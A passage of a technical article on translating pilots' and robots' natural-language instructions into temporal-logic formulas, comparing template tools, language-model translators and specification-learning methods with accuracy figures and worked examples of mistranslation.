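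An expert can prevent this by adding patterns for a particular job. For a mine-inspection rover, Schön and colleagues wrote a blasting pattern that requires the rover to leave the blast zone within a time limit after it places a charge. An airline could offer a "stay out unless cleared" pattern with weak until built in, so its pilots would not need to learn how weak until differs from until.

A small library of patterns can cover many instructions. In a set of 678 instructions for a robot that visits places, carries objects and takes photos, eight patterns were enough to express 674 of the formulas, although Schön and colleagues chose the patterns after looking at those formulas. Nested instructions, such as "Whenever you are at A, stay out of R until you reach B", are harder to cover because they put one pattern inside another, and a library would need a separate entry for every such combination.

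NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) presents its templates as restricted English. Take the rule "start down within 30 seconds of any descent instruction". In FRET, an author could write:

When descent_instructed the aircraft shall within 30 seconds satisfy descending

The sentence has slots for the condition, the component that must act, the timing and the response. FRET applies a "when" condition at the moment it becomes true. Let i mean "a descent instruction is in force" and m mean "the aircraft is descending". With one-second steps, the rule becomes:

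(i → F≤30 m) ∧ G ((¬i ∧ X i) → X F≤30 m)

The part before the ∧ covers an instruction that is already in force at the start, and the rest covers any that comes later.

The simpler formula given earlier, G (i → F≤30 m), works only if i is true just at the moment the controller speaks. If i stays true while the instruction is in force, an aircraft that levels off at its assigned altitude soon violates the formula because it is no longer descending. An author who uses the template avoids this mistake even without thinking of it.

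*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* explains that FRET produces both past-time and future-time formulas. In past-time form, the clearance rule becomes "whenever the aircraft is in R, a clearance has come now or earlier", which is equivalent to stating the rule with weak until.

Other programs then check whether the requirements are realizable, meaning that some controller could satisfy them whatever its surroundings do. This check would catch a rule that requires that clearance be given, but not a rule that is too weak, because a weak rule is easy to satisfy. Someone still has to read the sentence and notice that it allows too much.

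Users also have to learn the restricted language and its special cases. That is reasonable for a mission planner who writes standing rules the day before, but it would be slow for a pilot who has just received a new instruction.

### Translating an ordinary sentence

A language model lets the pilot state the instruction without using a template. Ping and colleagues trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on 20,000 sentences, each paired with an STL formula. A larger model had written out the reasoning from each sentence to its formula, and the small model learned to produce both the reasoning and the formula. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the small model for valid syntax and for similarity to the correct formula.

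The trained model reproduced the reference formula exactly for 98.0 per cent of 4,000 held-out sentences and got about 80 wrong. Without the written reasoning and the reinforcement learning, the same model scored 93.3 per cent. With no special training, it scored 45.2 per cent, but the model is too small for that score to show what current large models can do untrained.

Exact matching can understate accuracy, because it counts a correct formula in a different form as wrong. But the test sentences came from the same dataset as the training sentences, and a pilot's own wording could be harder to translate. Even with 98 per cent accuracy, a pilot who gives ten instructions has an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong formula, if the errors are independent.

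Schön and colleagues compared two recent large models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with small models that can run on a robot. They gave the large models rules and examples but no special training. They counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Translator | Robot errands (678 instructions) | Formula structures not used in training (1,992) | Mine rover (599) |
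|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translators | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model, specially trained | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

Their own translators use a classifier with 421 million parameters instead of generating text. For the errands and the rover, the classifier answers a fixed list of questions about the instruction, such as whether it names a place to avoid, and a program puts the answers into templates. This takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, so an aircraft without a data link could use it. For new structures, the classifier builds the formula one level at a time, which takes about seven seconds.

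Every output is a valid formula, but it may not express what the pilot meant. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that language models usually get the syntax right but get the meaning right much less often.

The mine rover's commands use a fixed vocabulary of 36 propositions and fall into eleven families, which probably explains much of the high accuracy on them. An operator could similarly make translation easier by limiting which instructions the system accepts. The middle column contains nested formulas over colours, some much stranger than anything a pilot would ask for. The robot-errand data contain some typos and inconsistent names, so a perfect score on them may have been impossible.

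*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) examined what makes translation hard across 1,475 formulas. Success fell as the formula's automaton grew and as its temporal operators were nested more deeply, while sentence length had a less consistent effect. A long list of places to visit may therefore be easier to translate than a short sentence with one condition inside another.

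Language models have also mistranslated requirements from real documents. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems when given no examples. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* tested six newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from software documents. They were right on the first attempt between 63 and 83 per cent of the time.

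One of those requirements permitted a manual override except under two conditions, and the models translated it correctly in only 17 per cent of attempts. They often wrote a formula that permitted the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when either did. A similar flight rule would be "you may enter R except during live firing". Let f mean "firing is under way" and e mean "entry is permitted". The mistaken formula is G (¬f → e), which remains true if the system also permits entry during firing. The missing prohibition is G (f → ¬e).

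A formula can also have the right structure but refer to the wrong place. A keep-out formula, for example, does not protect the intended restricted area if it names a different one. *GinSign* (2025) tested Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, for this kind of error. Lang2LTL was one of a group of translators that got the structure right in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, but its accuracy fell to between 39 and 74 per cent, depending on the domain, when the propositions also had to refer to the right things.

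### Why a planner executes a wrong translation

A planner never compares its path with the pilot's sentence. It looks for any path that satisfies the formula. Suppose the pilot says "stay out of R, and reach H within 600 seconds", and the translator writes "eventually" where it should write "always":

F≤600 ¬r ∧ F≤600 h

The aircraft starts outside R, so it satisfies the keep-out part in the first second. In the planner's constraints, "always outside R" would have required a switch to be on at every time step, but "eventually outside R" requires one to be on at only a single step. The solver turns on the switch for the first step and can then send the aircraft straight through R. It may also report a comfortable margin, because it measures the margin against the wrong formula.

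A reward, shield or monitor built from a wrong formula would contain the same error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that a checker using a wrong formula can pass an unsafe plan and so give false assurance.

Translation mistakes that make the instruction too strict are easier to notice than those that make it too loose. If the translator writes 60 seconds instead of 600, there may be no possible plan, and the system then reports a conflict or starts a repair. A mistake that makes the instruction too loose triggers neither response. A designer can limit the damage by taking permanent no-fly zones from a map instead of the translation, but a temporary closure that only the pilot mentions still depends on the translation.

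A tool could check its work by translating the sentence several times and comparing the formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on the first attempt, yet only 37 per cent of the pairs of formulas it wrote for the same requirement had the same form. Some of the differing formulas meant the same thing, so software should test for logical equivalence instead of comparing the text. If the formulas are not equivalent, that would be a good reason to ask the pilot. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, since several models made the same mistake about the manual override.

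### VernaCopter checks the path

van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VernaCopter*, add a check that compares the planned path with the original instruction. Their system for a simulated quadcopter works as follows:

1. GPT-4o translates the user's instruction into STL.
2. A second language model corrects the syntax, and a solver plans a path. If the solver fails, the formula goes back for correction.
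3. A program describes the path in words, stating for each object whether the drone is always inside its boundary, always outside, or inside only at certain times.
4. Another language model compares this description with the instruction and suggests changes to the translator.
5. The user sees the path and accepts or rejects it.

In the example with the wrong "eventually", the description might read "inside R from 210 to 260 seconds", and either the language model or the pilot could spot the mistake. But the check examines only one path. If the shortest route to H happened to miss R, the description would show no problem and the mistake would go unnoticed. The planner could then send the aircraft through R the next time it looked for a route, for example after a change in the wind.

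van de Laar and colleagues compared their system with one in which the language model wrote the path directly. In one task, the drone had to reach a goal among closely spaced obstacles. In the other, it had to fetch a key to open a door before it could reach a chest.

| Task and outcome | VernaCopter | Path written by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles: reached the goal | 50 of 50 | 23 of 45 |
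| Obstacles: no collision | 50 of 50 | 16 of 45 |
| Treasure hunt: reached the goal | 50 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Treasure hunt: no collision | 50 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

The results are strong evidence that GPT-4o was better at writing a formula for a solver than at working out coordinates. They are much weaker evidence about translation, because each set of 50 trials repeated a single instruction. The treasure-hunt instruction was also very explicit, and even included the fact that the door would open when the drone reached the key. Van de Laar and colleagues did not test the checking steps separately, and they note that the planner already did well without repeated correction. We therefore can't tell from these trials how often the checks would catch a wrong formula.

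### Learning from a commander's debriefs

Pilots may find it easier to judge a flight than to state everything that made it acceptable. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) inferred formulas from such judgements. They simulated 24 large-force exercises, which are air-combat training missions. Each had 18 friendly aircraft, two of which had to attack a ground target within a set time window. An expert acting as mission commander debriefed every run and decided whether the friendly side had met each of three objectives.

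The software searched for formulas made of three kinds of clause: something must always hold, something must eventually happen, or one thing must happen before another. It built these clauses from a list of propositions, such as "the assigned target has been hit". For each objective, it estimated the probability of different combinations of clauses, given the commander's verdicts.

This calculation favours stricter formulas when successful runs satisfy them, because a run is less likely to satisfy five clauses by accident than three. Each extra clause doubles the weight that a successful run gives to a formula, so a formula with five clauses gains a factor of four over one with three whenever a run satisfies both. A run that violates the formula cancels the contribution of about four runs that satisfy it.

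Shah and colleagues inferred formulas from 18 runs at a time and tested them on the other six, repeating this until they had tested on every run. They compared the formulas with neural networks trained on the same verdicts. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the "achieved" and "failed" verdicts, weighted by how often each occurred.

| Objective | Inferred formulas | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
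| Gain and maintain air superiority | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Destroy the target within the time window | 0.68 to 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.88 | 0.48 |

The neural networks were weak baselines because they always predicted the more common verdict. The best score also came on the easiest objective, since one of the available propositions was whether friendly losses had reached 25 per cent, which is almost the objective itself.

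Even there, the software added clauses that the objective did not need. With all 24 runs, its formula for limiting friendly losses also required the friendly side to release its weapons and shoot down 75 per cent of the enemy aircraft. These events often accompanied low losses in the exercises, so the software treated them as requirements.

Such clauses do little harm if a commander uses the formula only to grade exercises like these. They could be dangerous as instructions to a learned policy. A policy told to limit losses might pursue enemy aircraft it should have avoided. In the running example, if every accepted flight happened to pass north of R, the software might add "pass north of R" and rule out a good southern route.

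A commander can find a doubtful clause by reading the formula, since each clause is short and covers one event or one pair of events. This is harder with a neural network, which outputs a result without listing the conditions behind it. The software could also show the commander a flight that breaks only the doubtful clause and let the commander accept or reject that flight.

### Choosing which flights to ask about

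Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build the whole method around such questions. Like the PICK tool described earlier, their program asks about runs that separate one formula from another, and it deletes every formula that disagrees with the user's verdict. PICK starts from a few candidates, while this program generates its own. If able, the user also answers simple questions about what was wrong. The method works like this:

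1. The user judges some initial runs, ten in the experiments.
2. The program lists every formula up to a chosen size that agrees with those verdicts and takes one of the smallest as its current guess.
3. It compares the guess with one rival at a time and asks the user about a run that separates them. If there is no such run, the two formulas mean the same thing, and it drops the rival.
4. It stops when it can no longer tell any remaining rival from its guess.

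Suppose the current guess for the running example is (¬r U c) ∧ F h, with strong until, and the alternative is (¬r W c) ∧ F h, with weak until. The program looks for the shortest run that satisfies one formula but not the other. The empty run violates both, because both require a visit to H. The shortest run that works has the single entry {h}. It satisfies F h, and if the flight ends there, it satisfies the weak until but not the strong one.

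The pilot sees only a question such as "The aircraft reached H. It never entered R, and no clearance came. Is that acceptable?" If the pilot answers yes, the tool eliminates the strong-until formula and every other formula that rejects this flight.

The program might next compare weak until with G (r → c), the form for clearances that can lapse. A table shows how two verdicts single out one of the three rules:

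| Flight, ending at H | ¬r U c | ¬r W c | G (r → c) | Pilot's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearance, never enters R | rejects | accepts | accepts | acceptable |
| Clearance comes, controller withdraws it, aircraft enters R | accepts | accepts | rejects | unacceptable |

Only G (r → c) agrees with both verdicts, so the pilot has resolved an ambiguity in "until cleared" by judging two flights.

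Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, with five random starts for each. When the program compared its guess with every rival, it found a correct formula in all 180 runs. For 20 of the targets, it could ask about any sequence of events, and it needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond the initial ten. The other 16 were set in simulated worlds, such as an office and a taxi grid, where it could ask only about sequences that were possible there. Those needed 2.5 more on average.

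When the program stopped after failing to separate its guess from the three highest-ranked rivals, instead of comparing it with every rival, its success rate in the simulated worlds fell to between 50 and 80 per cent, depending on how it ranked them. Random testing rarely revealed these failures, with 60 test runs exposing only three of the 135 wrong formulas from the simulated worlds. A pilot who tried a finished formula on a few dozen random flights could easily miss the same kind of mistake.

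The running example would already be hard for the program to handle. Even without the deadline, it takes nine symbols in Roy and Huang's grammar, counting ¬r as one, while their largest target had seven. In a trial with a limit of nine symbols, the program generated 31.4 million formulas, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The method also can't represent time in seconds, so the 600-second limit would have to be a proposition, as in the LTL version.

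A user's answers about what was wrong can narrow the search. If the user confirms that something required is missing, for example, the program can look first at formulas that require an event. Correct answers reduced the number of verdicts needed by up to 16 per cent. Wrong answers did no harm when the program used them only to decide which candidate formulas to compare first, but when it used wrong answers to restrict the search, the success rate fell to between 54 and 74 per cent.

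### What a mistaken verdict does

Roy and Huang used a simulated teacher that never misjudged a run, but a real pilot sometimes will. If the pilot misreads the first question above and rejects the flight that never received clearance, the program deletes weak until and G (r → c) and keeps strong until. Later correct answers cannot restore the deleted formulas. The program might finish with strong until, or with a longer formula that fits the mistake and all the correct verdicts, and either way it would give no warning.

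The more questions the program asks, the more likely the pilot is to answer one wrongly. At the error rates for single traces in Greenman's study, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 independent verdicts is 39 per cent for the researchers and 87 per cent for the students. Pilots might do better with flights described in familiar terms, but the program should at least repeat the most important questions in different words. Roy and Huang leave the handling of mistaken verdicts to future work.

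The method of Shah and colleagues tolerates mistaken verdicts better, because a contradiction makes a formula less likely but does not eliminate it. With enough correct verdicts, the method can still find the right formula despite a few mistakes. But it can also keep a false clause that some of the data contradict. In a test on 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table, the most probable formula required the fork to be placed before the spoon, although there was no such rule and four of the demonstrations violated that order.
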